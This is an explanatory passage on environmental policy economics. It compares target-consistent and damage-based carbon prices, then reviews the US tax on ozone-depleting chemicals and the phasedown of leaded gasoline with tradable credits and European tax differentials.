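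A straight line is also unlikely to be the cheapest path. In the benchmark case, the price roughly doubles between 2025 and 2030, from 52 dollars to about 104. If the country cut one more tonne in 2025 and one fewer in 2030, total emissions would be the same. The earlier cut would cost 52 dollars, or about 66 dollars by 2030 with interest at 5 percent, and would save 104 dollars in 2030. A slower start may be easier for firms and voters. But the least-cost result of Baumol and Oates applies to how cuts are divided among polluters at one time, so it doesn't show that the timing is right.

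### The case against damage-based prices

The economists Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz are the best-known advocates of target-consistent prices. They argue in *The Social Cost of Carbon, Risk, Distribution, Market Failures* (2021) that if models captured everything important, the price based on damages would, under some conditions, equal the price based on the target. In practice, the standard models produced much lower prices and implied that the world should accept about 3.5 to 4°C of warming, while governments had agreed to aim for 1.5 to 2°C. Stern and Stiglitz conclude that the models were wrong.

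Stern, Stiglitz and colleagues (2022), in *A Social Cost of Carbon Consistent with a Net-Zero Climate Goal*, list the flaws:

- The models can't account properly for extreme risks, especially those to which no one can attach a probability.
- Most of them take economic growth as given, so warming can't slow it and clean innovation can't speed it up.
- Their discount rates are too high. At 3 percent a year, it is not worth spending more than $5.20 today to prevent 100 dollars of damage a century from now. At 7 percent, the limit is about 12 cents.
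- They average over rich and poor people, although the poor usually suffer earliest and most.
- They ignore other market failures, such as too little research and deadly air pollution, and so make cutting emissions look more expensive than it is.
- Their results are extremely sensitive to assumptions. Published estimates run from below zero to more than 2,000 dollars a tonne.

The last flaw makes the estimates imprecise but doesn't make them too low. The others tend to push the price down, but modellers can correct several of them. Stern and colleagues themselves cite an update of DICE that brought its optimal temperature path into line with the Paris Agreement, and they expect that fixing just a few flaws would roughly close the gap between target-based and damage-based prices.

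For the United States, the damage-based price is now higher than the target-consistent one. In December 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a new social cost of carbon, with a central figure of 190 dollars for a tonne emitted in 2020 and 230 dollars for one emitted in 2030. The 2030 figure is about twice the top of the range that Kaufman and colleagues found for that year, which was 77 to 124 dollars on a path to net zero in 2050. If both estimates are right, the country should cut emissions faster than that path requires, because the next cut would cost less than the damage it prevents. A target-consistent price can't be used to test whether the path is fast enough, because it is calculated from that path.

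In 2017, an international commission led by Stern and Stiglitz recommended a carbon price of 50 to 100 dollars a tonne by 2030. It drew on the prices at which clean technologies become competitive and on national and global models. By 2022, with stricter targets and higher emissions, Stern and colleagues regarded 100 dollars as the minimum. They also suggested, as a compromise, that governments required to use damage models add a ceiling on greenhouse gas concentrations to them. The resulting price reflects the cost of staying below the ceiling as well as the estimated damage.

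### Objections and replies

Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2021) answered Stern and Stiglitz in *Keep climate policy focused on the social cost of carbon*. Their main objection is that a target-consistent price contains no information about the benefits of cutting emissions. Somebody still has to choose between net zero in 2050 and in 2060, and it is hard to see how they could without some idea of the damage. In Kaufman and colleagues' benchmark, choosing 2050 over 2060 raises the 2025 price from 32 to 52 dollars. Aldy and colleagues add that a government with no target would have a price of zero.

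Stern and colleagues reply that governments had already weighed the risks of warming against the cost of limiting it when they agreed on the Paris targets, and that these governments knew what the standard models recommended. This is a reasonable defence of treating the target, much like a safe minimum standard, as evidence of what risk people consider acceptable. It is a weaker defence of a particular year or price, since the Paris Agreement lets each country decide how fast to cut emissions.

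The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American advocacy group that opposes most climate regulation, objects to the proposal on different grounds in *Social Cost of Carbon* (2022). It accuses Stern and colleagues of fitting the analysis to the policy, and of calling the result a "social cost" to make a political target look scientific. Aldy and colleagues, who support strong climate policy, also object to the name, and they are right, because the price is an estimate of abatement cost. Calling it a social cost hides the fact that someone chose the target.

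CEI also says that 77 to 124 dollars a tonne would come nowhere near achieving net zero, citing a study in which a tax of 1,500 dollars cuts emissions by only 80 percent by 2050. But Kaufman and colleagues estimated that price for 2030, when the country would still be emitting more than half as much as in 2005. The comparison does show that the price needed for the first cuts is a poor guide to the cost of the last ones.

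#### Other policies change the price

Aldy and colleagues point out that a target-consistent price depends on what else the government is expected to do. When Britain's target was an 80 percent cut by 2050, its analysts assumed that the country would buy emission cuts from abroad after 2030, and this assumption lowered the price substantially.

Kaufman and colleagues see the link to other policies as an advantage, because a carbon price can't correct every market failure. But other policies can lower the carbon price needed to meet a target while raising the total cost of meeting it. In the example with the 110-tonne standard, suppose a separate rule makes the first plant cut its emissions to 30 tonnes. The second can now emit 80, so a tax of 40 dollars is enough instead of 60. Total abatement costs nevertheless rise from 2,700 to 2,850 dollars, because the first plant's last tonne costs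 70 dollars to cut and the second's only 40. The extra 150 dollars is wasted unless the rule also fixes some other problem.

The same reasoning applies between countries. If each country sets a carbon price from its own target, marginal abatement costs are equal within countries but not across them. Aldy and colleagues prefer the social cost of carbon partly because every country could use the same global figure.

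#### Abatement costs are uncertain too

Many models reach strict targets only by assuming that the world will rapidly build power stations that burn plants or wood and bury the carbon dioxide. Partly for this reason, the 2030 carbon prices in the IPCC's 2018 report for limiting warming to 1.5°C ranged from 135 to more than 5,000 dollars a tonne. Aldy and colleagues find that published prices for a 2°C target vary more than the US government's simulations of the social cost of carbon.

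Looking only ten years ahead narrows the range to between 77 and 124 dollars, but those estimates still come from one model. Bistline, Binsted and colleagues (2025), in *Policy implications of net-zero emissions*, compared 14 models of the United States reaching net zero in 2050. Each dollar on the carbon price reduced emissions by 0.06 to 0.31 percent relative to current policies, depending on the model. At those rates, a 20 percent cut would require about 65 dollars a tonne in the most responsive model and about 330 in the least responsive.

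A mistake about abatement costs is easier to discover than a mistake about damages. If the carbon price is too low, emissions stay above the target path, and the government can see this within a few years and raise the price, but nobody can check a forecast of damage in 2200. This seems the best argument for target-consistent prices, provided that a few years of excess emissions do no irreversible harm. If they might, the government needs a limit on emissions as well as a price.

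### What governments use

Most official carbon values are figures that civil servants use to decide whether a project or regulation is worth its cost, not taxes that emitters pay. A rule that cuts emissions at 80 dollars a tonne, and has no other benefits, passes if the carbon value is 100 dollars a tonne but fails if it is 50.

Britain has used carbon values consistent with its emissions target since 2009, when its central value for 2030 was 70 pounds a tonne. After Parliament replaced the 80 percent target with net zero in 2019, the government reviewed its values, and in September 2021 it published a central value of 280 pounds for 2030, with a range of 50 percent either way. In France, a commission led by the economist Alain Quinet recommended 100 euros for 2030 in 2008. A second commission under Quinet recommended 250 euros in 2019, based on the stricter target of net zero by 2050. Even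 after adjusting for inflation, both countries' values rose steeply without any new estimate of climate damage.

Neither government charges polluters that much across the economy. France's carbon tax on fuels was 44.60 euros a tonne in 2018, and the government cancelled the next increase after the yellow vest protests.

The United States has based its carbon values on damages. Since 1981, presidents of both parties have required agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major rules, and a federal appeals court ruled in a case about fuel economy standards that the government could not simply leave out the benefits of lower emissions. Aldy and colleagues doubted that a price calculated without estimating benefits would satisfy such requirements. Stern and colleagues replied that choosing the target had already involved comparing benefits with costs, at least implicitly.

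The table shows the central federal value for a tonne emitted in 2030. The figures are in dollars of different years, but inflation explains little of the variation.

| Date | Federal value for 2030 |
|---|---|
| 2016, under Obama | $50 |
| From 2017, under Trump | $8 |
| February 2021, interim value under Biden | $62 |
| December 2023, EPA | $230 |
| Since May 2025, under Trump | None in most analyses |

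The fall to 8 dollars came mainly from leaving out damage in other countries. President Trump had disbanded the interagency group that calculated the social cost of carbon in March 2017 (*Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide*, Issues in Science and Technology). President Biden restored the group in 2021, and Trump disbanded it again by executive order on 20 January 2025. In the same order, he told the EPA to consider removing the social cost of carbon from federal permitting and regulatory decisions. In May 2025 the White House office that reviews regulations instructed agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly requires it.

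Aldy and colleagues expected regular scientific review to make a damage-based value harder to undercut than a political target. The EPA's figure was peer reviewed but lasted little more than a year in federal policy. A target-consistent value would probably have done no better, because Trump also ordered the country's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on the first day of his second term. Britain's values have a firmer basis because the Climate Change Act of 2008 makes its emissions target legally binding, though the Conservative Party promised in October 2025 to repeal the act.

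## A tax alongside a phaseout for ozone-depleting chemicals

A government can also tax a pollutant that it is already limiting by law. The United States taxed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) during their phaseout, a schedule of falling production caps that ended in a ban. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and aerosol cans. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation.

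### When a tax adds something to a cap

Suppose users who already buy q tonnes of CFCs will pay up to 100 − q dollars above the cost of production for the next tonne. The government gives producers 60 tradable one-tonne permits. Users bid up the price until they want only 60 tonnes, which happens at 40 dollars above cost. The producers keep that 40 dollars on each tonne, for a total scarcity profit of 2,400 dollars.

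Now the government adds a tax of 25 dollars a tonne. Users will still pay 40 dollars above cost for the sixtieth tonne, so producers still make 60 tonnes and charge the same price, but they keep only 15 of the 40 dollars on each tonne. The tax moves 1,500 dollars from producers to the government and does not reduce ozone depletion.

A tax of 50 dollars is higher than the 40-dollar permit price, so it reduces the quantity. Users buy only 50 tonnes, ten permits go unused, and the permit price falls to zero.

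| Policy | Tonnes sold | Price above cost | Tax revenue | Producers' scarcity profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 60 | 60 | $40 | $0 | $2,400 |
| Cap of 60, tax of $25 | 60 | $40 | $1,500 | $900 |
| Cap of 60, tax of $50 | 50 | $50 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Cap of 40, tax of $50 | 40 | $60 | $2,000 | $400 |

In the last row, the phaseout has lowered the cap to 40 tonnes. Scarcity alone then raises the price to 60 dollars above cost, so the 50-dollar tax no longer affects the quantity sold. To keep sales below the cap, the tax has to rise faster than the permit price would have risen without it.

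### From a treaty to a ban in eight years

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying stratospheric ozone. The Clinton White House's *Stratospheric Ozone* recounts that governments hesitated to give up useful chemicals on the basis of an unproven hypothesis. They began with limited measures and tightened them as the evidence grew.

| Date | Decision |
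|---|---|
| 1978 | The United States bans nonessential aerosol cans containing CFCs |
| September 1987 | Countries sign the Montreal Protocol, which freezes CFC production at 1986 levels by 1989 and halves it by 1998 |
| June 1990 | In London, they agree that industrialized countries will end production of CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers) by 2000 |
| February 1992 | The United States moves its own date for CFCs to the end of 1995 |
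| November 1992 | In Copenhagen, the other industrialized countries accept the end of 1995 for CFCs, and all agree on the end of 1993 for halons |
| 31 December 1995 | American production ends, apart from a few exempt uses |

Developing countries had until 2010 to stop making CFCs. The American government carried out its part of the phaseout with allowances that producers and importers could trade, with some restrictions. The EPA adopted the 1995 date in response to petitions from industry as well as environmental groups, according to its page *The Accelerated Phaseout of Class I Ozone-Depleting Substances*.

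### How the American tax worked

Congress created the tax in the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1989, and it took effect on 1 January 1990, six months after the Protocol's freeze on CFCs began. The Internal Revenue Code's *Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, Etc* gives the formula:

tax per pound = base rate × ozone-depletion factor

The factor measures how much ozone a pound of the chemical destroys compared with a pound of CFC-11. It is 1 for CFC-12, the refrigerant in most car air conditioners at the time, 0.8 for CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics, and 10 for halon-1301. The tax covered eight chemicals at first and 20 from 1991.

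| Year | Base rate per pound |
|---|---|
| 1990 | $1.37 |
| 1992 | $1.67 |
| 1993 | $3.35 |
| 1994 | $4.35 |
| 1995 | $5.35 |

The law has added 45 cents a year since 1995, which brought the rate to $17.95 in 2023.

Weighting the tax by ozone depletion follows the Pigouvian principle that chemicals should be taxed in proportion to the harm they do. But Congress made large exceptions. In 1993 the formula would have set a tax of $33.50 on a pound of halon-1301, but a special rate reduced it to 25 cents. A pound of CFC-12 was therefore taxed 13 times as much as a pound of halon-1301, although it did only a tenth as much damage to ozone. No one derived the base rate from an estimate of marginal damage, so even the full tax was not a Pigouvian price.

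A tax that rises on a known date gives firms a reason to stock up beforehand. Congress therefore taxed stocks that dealers and manufacturers held on 1 January at the difference between the old and new rates. A dealer holding 10,000 pounds of CFC-12 at the start of 1993 owed 16,800 dollars, so buying early saved no tax. Stocks of less than 400 pounds were exempt that year, according to Boroshok's *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993*.

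Imported goods paid the tax too, whether they contained the chemicals or foreign factories had used them in production. Otherwise a company could have avoided it by moving its factory abroad. Rooper (2024), in *What Fixing the Ozone Layer Can Teach Us About Carbon Import Fees*, describes three ways for an importer to calculate the bill:

- The importer can document exactly how much of each chemical the foreign factory used.
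- It can look up the amount in a government table based on American production methods. The table gives 0.344 pounds of CFC-12 for a household dehumidifier, so the tax on one was 47 cents in 1990.
- If a product isn't in the table and the importer has no data, it pays 1 percent of the product's value. This usually costs more than the other methods, which encourages importers to find out what their suppliers use.

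The tax exempted recycled chemicals so that owners of existing air conditioners could keep them running and the same pound of chemical was not taxed twice. It also exempted feedstocks, which are chemicals that factories use up completely while making other chemicals.

### What the tax added to the phaseout

The tax policy researcher Andrew Hoerner argued in the 1990s that the tax had helped push American production well below the limits in the Protocol and the London amendments. Boroshok reports a competing view, that falling caps would have raised prices anyway and the tax mainly took the windfall from producers. Hoerner's view corresponds to the 50-dollar tax in the example, and the competing view corresponds to the 25-dollar tax.

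Production below the cap is evidence against the second view, because producers have no reason to leave valuable allowances unused. But it doesn't show how much of the gap the tax caused. In the example, the 50-dollar tax accounts for the whole ten-tonne gap between sales and the cap. Suppose instead that the tax is only five dollars and a cheap substitute lowers what users will pay for the next tonne to 55 − q dollars above cost. Users again buy 50 tonnes, but they would have bought 55 without the tax, so the substitute accounts for half of the gap.

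American companies had many other reasons to stop using CFCs. Makers of food packaging gave them up in 1988, two years before the tax began. Some electronics manufacturers found that they could clean circuit boards with water or citrus-based solvents, or skip the cleaning. In 1991, when the legal deadline was still 2000, DuPont, a leading CFC producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs by 1997. In 1993 it moved the date up to the end of 1994. An announced ban also affects purchases years before it takes effect, since few companies want a new cooling system that will outlast the supply of its refrigerant.

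The size of the tax is the best evidence that it mattered at first. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR) puts the initial $1.37 tax at about twice the price of the chemicals. If producers passed it on in full, buyers suddenly paid about three times as much while the caps were still fairly loose.

There is less evidence of an effect on drivers. CFC-12, used mainly in car air conditioners, brought in nearly two thirds of the tax revenue in 1993. Pasfield and Paeffgen (2013), in *How to Enforce a Carbon Tax*, report that owners would not pay 250 dollars to convert a car to another refrigerant while a refill cost less. By the time CFC-12 became expensive, most of them had bought newer cars that didn't need it. Smuggled and recycled CFC-12 helped keep the price down.

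The tax was not needed to end production. The special rate kept the tax on halons very low through 1993, yet their production ended on schedule that December. The European Union stopped making CFCs a year before the United States without an EU-wide tax of this kind. Most plausibly, the American tax sped up the early cuts and mostly raised money once the ban was near. Data on allowance prices would test this, because a positive price would mean the cap was limiting production. But those data would not show what a tax could have achieved alone, because the caps were in force before the tax began.

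The tax raised about 360 million dollars in 1990, 580 million in 1992, 757 million in 1993 and over a billion in 1994. Although sales were falling, revenue grew because the rate more than tripled. The money went into the general budget. The government could instead have collected the scarcity profit by auctioning the allowances, but it gave them to existing producers and importers based on their past business.

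### Smuggling and exempt uses

Factories in developing countries could legally make CFCs long after 1995, and their products were cheap. Pasfield and Paeffgen write that in the mid-1990s, illegal ozone-depleting chemicals were second only to cocaine among goods smuggled through the port of Miami. The EPA knew which companies held allowances but not who else was importing. Customs officers had that information but had not heard of the phaseout. The agencies began to work together after a border inspector near Miami had her car's air conditioning repaired, learned about the restrictions, and noticed how much of the refrigerant was entering Florida.

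Smugglers then began to disguise their cargo, often by labelling new chemicals as recycled. The label let them avoid both the tax and the ban through an exemption intended to help owners of old equipment. In 1997 almost all the halon-1301 that American companies imported from China was labelled as recycled, although China's only recycling plant could not have produced so much.

The tax could have made smuggling more profitable, as Pasfield and Paeffgen say it did, only by raising the market price. A smuggler who pays no tax and buys no allowance earns the market price minus his costs. In the example, adding a 25-dollar tax to the 60-tonne cap doesn't change the price, so it doesn't change his profit. Once the caps became tight, the phaseout was probably the main incentive to smuggle.

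The ban also had legal exceptions. Countries could approve production for essential uses that had no adequate substitute, such as the propellant in asthma inhalers. The United States taxed this propellant at a reduced rate of $1.67 a pound, and American pharmacies sold the most common CFC asthma inhaler until the end of 2008. The exceptions eased the ban for people who depended on the chemicals, but they required someone to judge which uses were essential.

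### Why governments chose a ban

In the earlier plant example, a tax drives emissions to zero if every tonne does more harm than it costs to remove. CFCs came close to that case. The EPA estimated in 1988 that the original Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the EPA had overstated the benefits a hundredfold, the true benefits would still exceed the costs. The estimate was for a treaty that only halved production, so it didn't prove that the last tonnes were worth eliminating, but it left little reason to search for a precise price.

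CFC-12 stays in the air for about a century, so only about 1 percent of the stock disappears each year. The stock grows as long as yearly emissions exceed that amount. A permanent tax that left a modest market for CFCs could therefore have kept chlorine levels high indefinitely. No government could be sure in advance how much a given tax would reduce sales.

A ban was also easier to enforce between countries. The Protocol prohibited trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined, so staying out meant losing access to the largest markets. A fund paid for developing countries to switch. Under an agreed tax, governments would have had to check each other's tax collection and any subsidies that offset the tax.

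Substitutes made the ban affordable. Few companies produced CFCs, and several of them could sell the replacements. The phaseout let users keep old equipment until it wore out, and trading let companies with cheap alternatives make cuts first. Some changes saved money, since new cooling systems for large buildings used less electricity.

The case is therefore poor evidence about banning a product that nobody knows how to replace. Even here, the phaseout shifted some of the harm to the climate, because hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a leading replacement, don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Countries agreed in 2016 to phase them down, which should prevent 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

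### The ozone layer since the ban

The amount of ozone-depleting chemicals above Antarctica has fallen by about a third from its peak around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), cites the 2022 international assessment's forecast that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the next assessment, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

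The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of the policy's effect. In 2025 the greatest loss of ozone was more than 25 percent below the 1990–2010 average, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole reached 10.5 million square miles, the largest in a decade, mainly because the winds that circle Antarctica in winter were unusually strong. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, said in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been the same as in 2000.

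The most serious known violation of the ban came to light in 2018, when Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues found that CFC-11 in the air was declining more slowly than expected. They calculated that emissions had risen by about a quarter after 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where some factories had been using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. Scientists had been able to detect the illegal production from the atmosphere without relying on government reports.

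Legal emissions are now the larger concern. Negotiators exempted feedstocks because they assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape into the air. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that such industrial emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. These emissions and space debris could together delay recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The American tax also exempts feedstocks at the point of sale and charges nothing for what later leaks.

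## Credits, tax differences and a ban for leaded gasoline

If every unit of a pollutant does more harm than it costs to remove, as was nearly true of CFCs, the best amount is zero. Economists call this a corner solution because the best choice is at the edge of the possible range. Leaded gasoline is a better-documented example because American regulators estimated what it would cost to remove the last of the lead.

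### When the right tax amounts to a ban

Suppose each tonne from the plant does 120 dollars of harm. The plant's marginal abatement cost is still 100 − e dollars, so even the last tonne costs only 100 dollars to remove. A tax of 120 dollars therefore makes the plant stop emitting. It spends 5,000 dollars on abatement, prevents 12,000 dollars of harm and pays no tax, just as it would under a ban.

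Any tax of 100 dollars or more ends the emissions, so the regulator doesn't need a precise estimate of the damage. The choice between a tax and a ban depends on what happens if the regulator is wrong. The table shows how much worse off society is than under the best policy.

| True situation | Tax of $90 | Tax of $120 | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is $120 a tonne, as expected | $250 | $0 | $0 |
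| Harm is only $80 | $50 | $200 | $200 |
| Harm is $120, but marginal abatement cost is 150 − e | $450 | $0 | $450 |

A ban protects against setting the tax too low, but it can prohibit something valuable. A tax of 120 dollars avoids this by letting the plant in the last row pay to keep emitting 30 tonnes that would each cost more than 120 dollars to remove.

If cuts cost three times as much until the plant installs new equipment, an immediate ban costs 15,000 dollars and prevents only 12,000 dollars of harm. A phaseout avoids this by giving the plant time to install the equipment. A ban is usually easier to enforce than a tax, because an inspector only has to detect pollution, while a tax collector has to measure it.

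### Falling limits on lead

American refiners began adding lead to gasoline in the 1920s as a cheap way to raise octane, which keeps fuel from igniting too early in the engine. The first federal rules were meant to protect catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust, because lead ruins them. From July 1974 all but the smallest gasoline retailers had to offer unleaded gasoline, and new cars with converters had to use it.

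EPA then limited the lead in gasoline. The table is based on the list of federal standards in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption* (Kerr and Newell, 2001) and leaves out the looser limits for small refineries.

| From | Limit on a refinery's average, in grams per gallon | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.5, counting leaded and unleaded gasoline together | None between refineries |
| November 1982 | 1.1, counting leaded gasoline only | Trading |
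| January 1985 | 1.1 | Trading and banking |
| July 1985 | 0.5 | Trading and banking |
| January 1986 | 0.1 | Use and sale of banked credits only |
| January 1988 | 0.1 | None |
| January 1996 | Ban for road vehicles | None |

The earlier limit was a lower number than 1.1 grams, but it had a loophole that let a refinery put more lead in each leaded gallon if more of its gasoline was unleaded. A refinery could add one gram per leaded gallon if half of its gasoline was unleaded, and two grams if three quarters was.

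According to *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003), these limits account for about 36 percent of the fall in lead use between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons. Most of the rest came from drivers replacing old cars with ones that needed unleaded fuel.

### The 1985 cost-benefit analysis

By the early 1980s that replacement was working less well than EPA had expected. In a 1983 survey, about 15.5 percent of the vehicles that needed unleaded gasoline were running on leaded. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), EPA's analysis of the 0.1-gram limit, estimated the limit's effects in 1986 as follows.

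| Effect in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Children's health | 600 |
| Adults' blood pressure | 5,897 |
| Less pollution from ruined converters | 222 |
| Lower car maintenance | 914 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Total benefits | 7,821 |
| Extra refining cost | 608 |

Benefits were about 13 times the cost, including those from lower blood pressure. Most of the blood pressure benefits came from about 5,000 avoided deaths, valued at one million dollars per statistical life. EPA did not rely on these benefits in setting the limit because the studies behind them were too new, but the other benefits alone were about three times the cost.

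The estimated benefit to children was probably much too low. The analysts expected the limit to keep 172,000 children below 25 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the level at which doctors recommended follow-up tests. They counted savings of 3,500 dollars per child on medical care and extra teaching, but left out lasting damage to children's minds and any benefit to children who were already below that level.

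These benefits are for the whole cut from 1.1 grams to 0.1, but whether a corner solution is optimal depends on the costs and benefits of removing the last unit. Newell and Rogers report EPA's separate estimate that going from 0.1 grams to zero in 1988 would cost refiners another 149 million dollars and bring benefits of 193 to 635 million. The last tenth of a gram would have cost nearly three times as much to remove as the average tenth before it, but even the low estimate of the benefits exceeded that cost.

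EPA nevertheless kept the 0.1-gram limit for a decade, mainly out of concern that older engines might need a little lead to protect their valves. GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986) reports that EPA had concluded from three studies that these engines needed 0.04 to 0.07 grams per gallon. But the US Army had switched many kinds of vehicles to unleaded gasoline in the 1970s without any detectable increase in valve problems. By EPA's own estimates, the lack of a ban cost the country between $44 million and $486 million in 1988. The annual loss presumably shrank as sales of leaded gasoline fell.

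Schwartz and colleagues also considered a Pigouvian charge on each gram of lead. If leaded gasoline still had to contain 0.1 grams for old engines, they expected the charge to bring nearly all of it down to that minimum, much as a uniform limit would. They doubted that EPA had the legal power to impose a charge, and thought the harm from waiting for Congress to pass one would outweigh the gain in efficiency. Schwartz (1994) later wrote that the analysis had neutralized the argument about cost, so the debate was about timing.

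The benefits were convincing partly because researchers could measure the harm. Lead levels in Americans' blood rose each summer, when people drove more, and fell over the years as refiners used less lead. Gasoline accounted for about half of the lead in people's blood during the 1970s. Researchers got similar results from experiments that changed the isotopes in gasoline lead so that they could recognize it in blood samples.

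Lead had harmed millions of people year after year before any government banned it, so analysts could estimate the damage per gram from experience instead of guessing the probability of something that had never happened. If a limit proved too loose, EPA could tighten it after a limited amount of harm, although the damage to an individual child could be permanent. With an uncertain catastrophe, regulators have neither advantage, because the first harm they observe may be the catastrophe itself.

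### Trading and banking credits

Credit trading helped make strict limits politically possible. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered relaxing the lead rules, and small refineries complained that they couldn't afford to comply. But some large refineries had already invested in making high-octane gasoline without lead, and didn't want their competitors to escape the same expense. *Leading the Charge*, a history of the program, argues that letting small refineries buy credits from large ones resolved this conflict, and that this mattered more than the money trading saved.

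Under the limit of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon, a refinery that made five million gallons with 0.9 grams in each earned credits for a million grams. It could sell the credits to a refinery that was above the limit. In 1985 it could also bank them and, after the limit fell to 0.1 grams, use them to make ten million gallons with 0.2 grams in each. Hahn (1989), in *Economic Prescriptions for Environmental Problems*, judged that of the early American permit programs, this one came by far the closest to an economist's ideal market.

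The rule limited lead per gallon rather than total lead, so a refinery that made more leaded gasoline could use more lead. Firms that blended alcohol into gasoline could therefore create credits to sell. Mixing one gallon of alcohol into ten gallons of gasoline with 1.1 grams of lead each produced 11 gallons that together contained 1.1 grams less than the limit allowed. About 300 blenders were reporting trades at the start of 1985 and twice as many a year later, compared with about 250 ordinary refineries. Newell and Rogers write that the blenders' reports were full of errors and slowed enforcement so much that a seller of invalid credits might disappear before EPA noticed. EPA could check lead use against the additive makers' sales, but it had more trouble checking how much gasoline a firm had produced, a figure it would not need under a ban.

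Refineries used the market heavily, and traded credits grew from about 7 percent of the lead in gasoline in 1983 to more than half in 1987. The savings are harder to establish because EPA did not collect full data on prices. In scattered reports, credits sold for less than one cent a gram before banking was allowed and two to five cents afterwards. Robert Hahn and Gordon Hester used these reports to estimate that the program saved hundreds of millions of dollars. *Transaction Costs and Tradable Permit Markets*, a study of 87 refineries, finds that the trouble of arranging trades wasted 10 to 20 percent of the potential gains.

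The best-known estimate of the savings from banking is probably too high. The Hamilton Project's *A US Cap and Trade System to Address Global Climate Change Appendix* (2023) attributes to EPA an estimate that banking saved about 20 percent, or 250 million dollars a year, compared with programs without it. But EPA expected the new limits to cost about 1,260 million dollars in total from 1985 to 1987. Twenty percent of that is about 250 million for the whole period, and EPA's 1985 analysis put the present value of the saving at about 200 million. Refineries banked more credits than EPA had predicted, so the saving may have been somewhat larger than it estimated.

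To study how the rules affected investment, Kerr and Newell followed 378 refineries from 1971 to 1995 and recorded when each installed isomerization, a process that raises octane without lead. A 10 percent increase in the stringency of the limits raised the rate of adoption by about 40 percent, an effect large enough to explain nearly all of the isomerization equipment they installed.

Trading also changed which refineries invested. When each refinery had to meet the limit alone, even those with high costs had a reason to buy the equipment. Under flexible rules, adoption shifted towards large and technically advanced refineries, which could comply more cheaply. Theory predicts this, but the comparison is imperfect because Kerr and Newell's flexible periods include most of the 1970s, before the federal limits took effect. Their results also don't show that trading increased investment overall.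 Refineries might have bought more equipment under a rigid limit, at a higher total cost.

### Taxing leaded petrol more heavily in Europe

American drivers had a financial reason to put leaded gasoline in cars that required unleaded. Unleaded cost less than two cents a gallon more to make than leaded, but about seven cents more at the pump. A driver who bought 500 gallons a year would pay 35 dollars more for unleaded and, by EPA's estimate, save only about 17 dollars in maintenance over 10,000 miles.

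Several European governments reversed the difference with a tax. The approximate figures for Britain and West Germany show how sales changed.

| Country and year | Extra tax on a litre of leaded petrol | Unleaded share of petrol sales |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1987 | 1p | Under 1% |
| Britain, 1990 | 3p | One third |
| Britain, 1993 | 5p | Just over half |
| West Germany, 1986 | 7 pfennigs | One tenth |
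| West Germany, 1990 | 8 pfennigs | Two thirds |

The British figures are fairly good evidence that the tax worked, because unleaded petrol had reached a third of the market before new cars needed catalytic converters. But filling stations were also starting to offer it in those years, so wider availability may explain part of the rise.

In 1990 the German tax difference was worth nearly 3p, about the same as Britain's, but unleaded petrol had twice the market share in Germany. West Germany had started earlier and had given tax breaks to buyers of cleaner cars. In 1988 it also banned leaded regular petrol, which left premium as the only leaded grade on sale. The tax difference was therefore only part of the reason for Germany's faster change.

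British leaded petrol contained at most 0.15 grams of lead per litre, so an extra 5p of tax per litre came to about 33p a gram, or roughly 50 American cents. That was about ten times the highest reported price of an American credit, yet nearly half of the petrol sold in Britain in 1993 was still leaded. Some old engines needed lead. Other drivers could have switched after a cheap engine adjustment, but didn't know this or didn't bother. A tax that should be high enough to end a harmful activity can therefore leave much of it in place. The European Union ended general sales of leaded petrol at the start of 2000, although a few countries had extra time.

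### The last country and the last uses

When the United Nations Environment Programme and its partners began a campaign against leaded petrol in 2002, drivers in more than 100 countries could still buy it. Substitutes had been on the market for decades, but some countries had old refineries or officials with a reason to delay. In 2010 Innospec, the main remaining maker of the lead additive, pleaded guilty to charges over bribes that had helped it sell the additive to Iraq and Indonesia. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for road vehicles, in July 2021, 25 years after the American ban.

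That ban did not cover aircraft, racing cars, boats or farm machinery. Small planes with piston engines still burn gasoline with up to about 2.1 grams of lead per gallon, some 20 times the American limit for cars in 1986. They are now the largest source of lead in American air. In 2023 EPA formally found that these emissions endanger public health. The Federal Aviation Administration and the industry aim to phase out leaded aviation fuel in the United States by the end of 2030.

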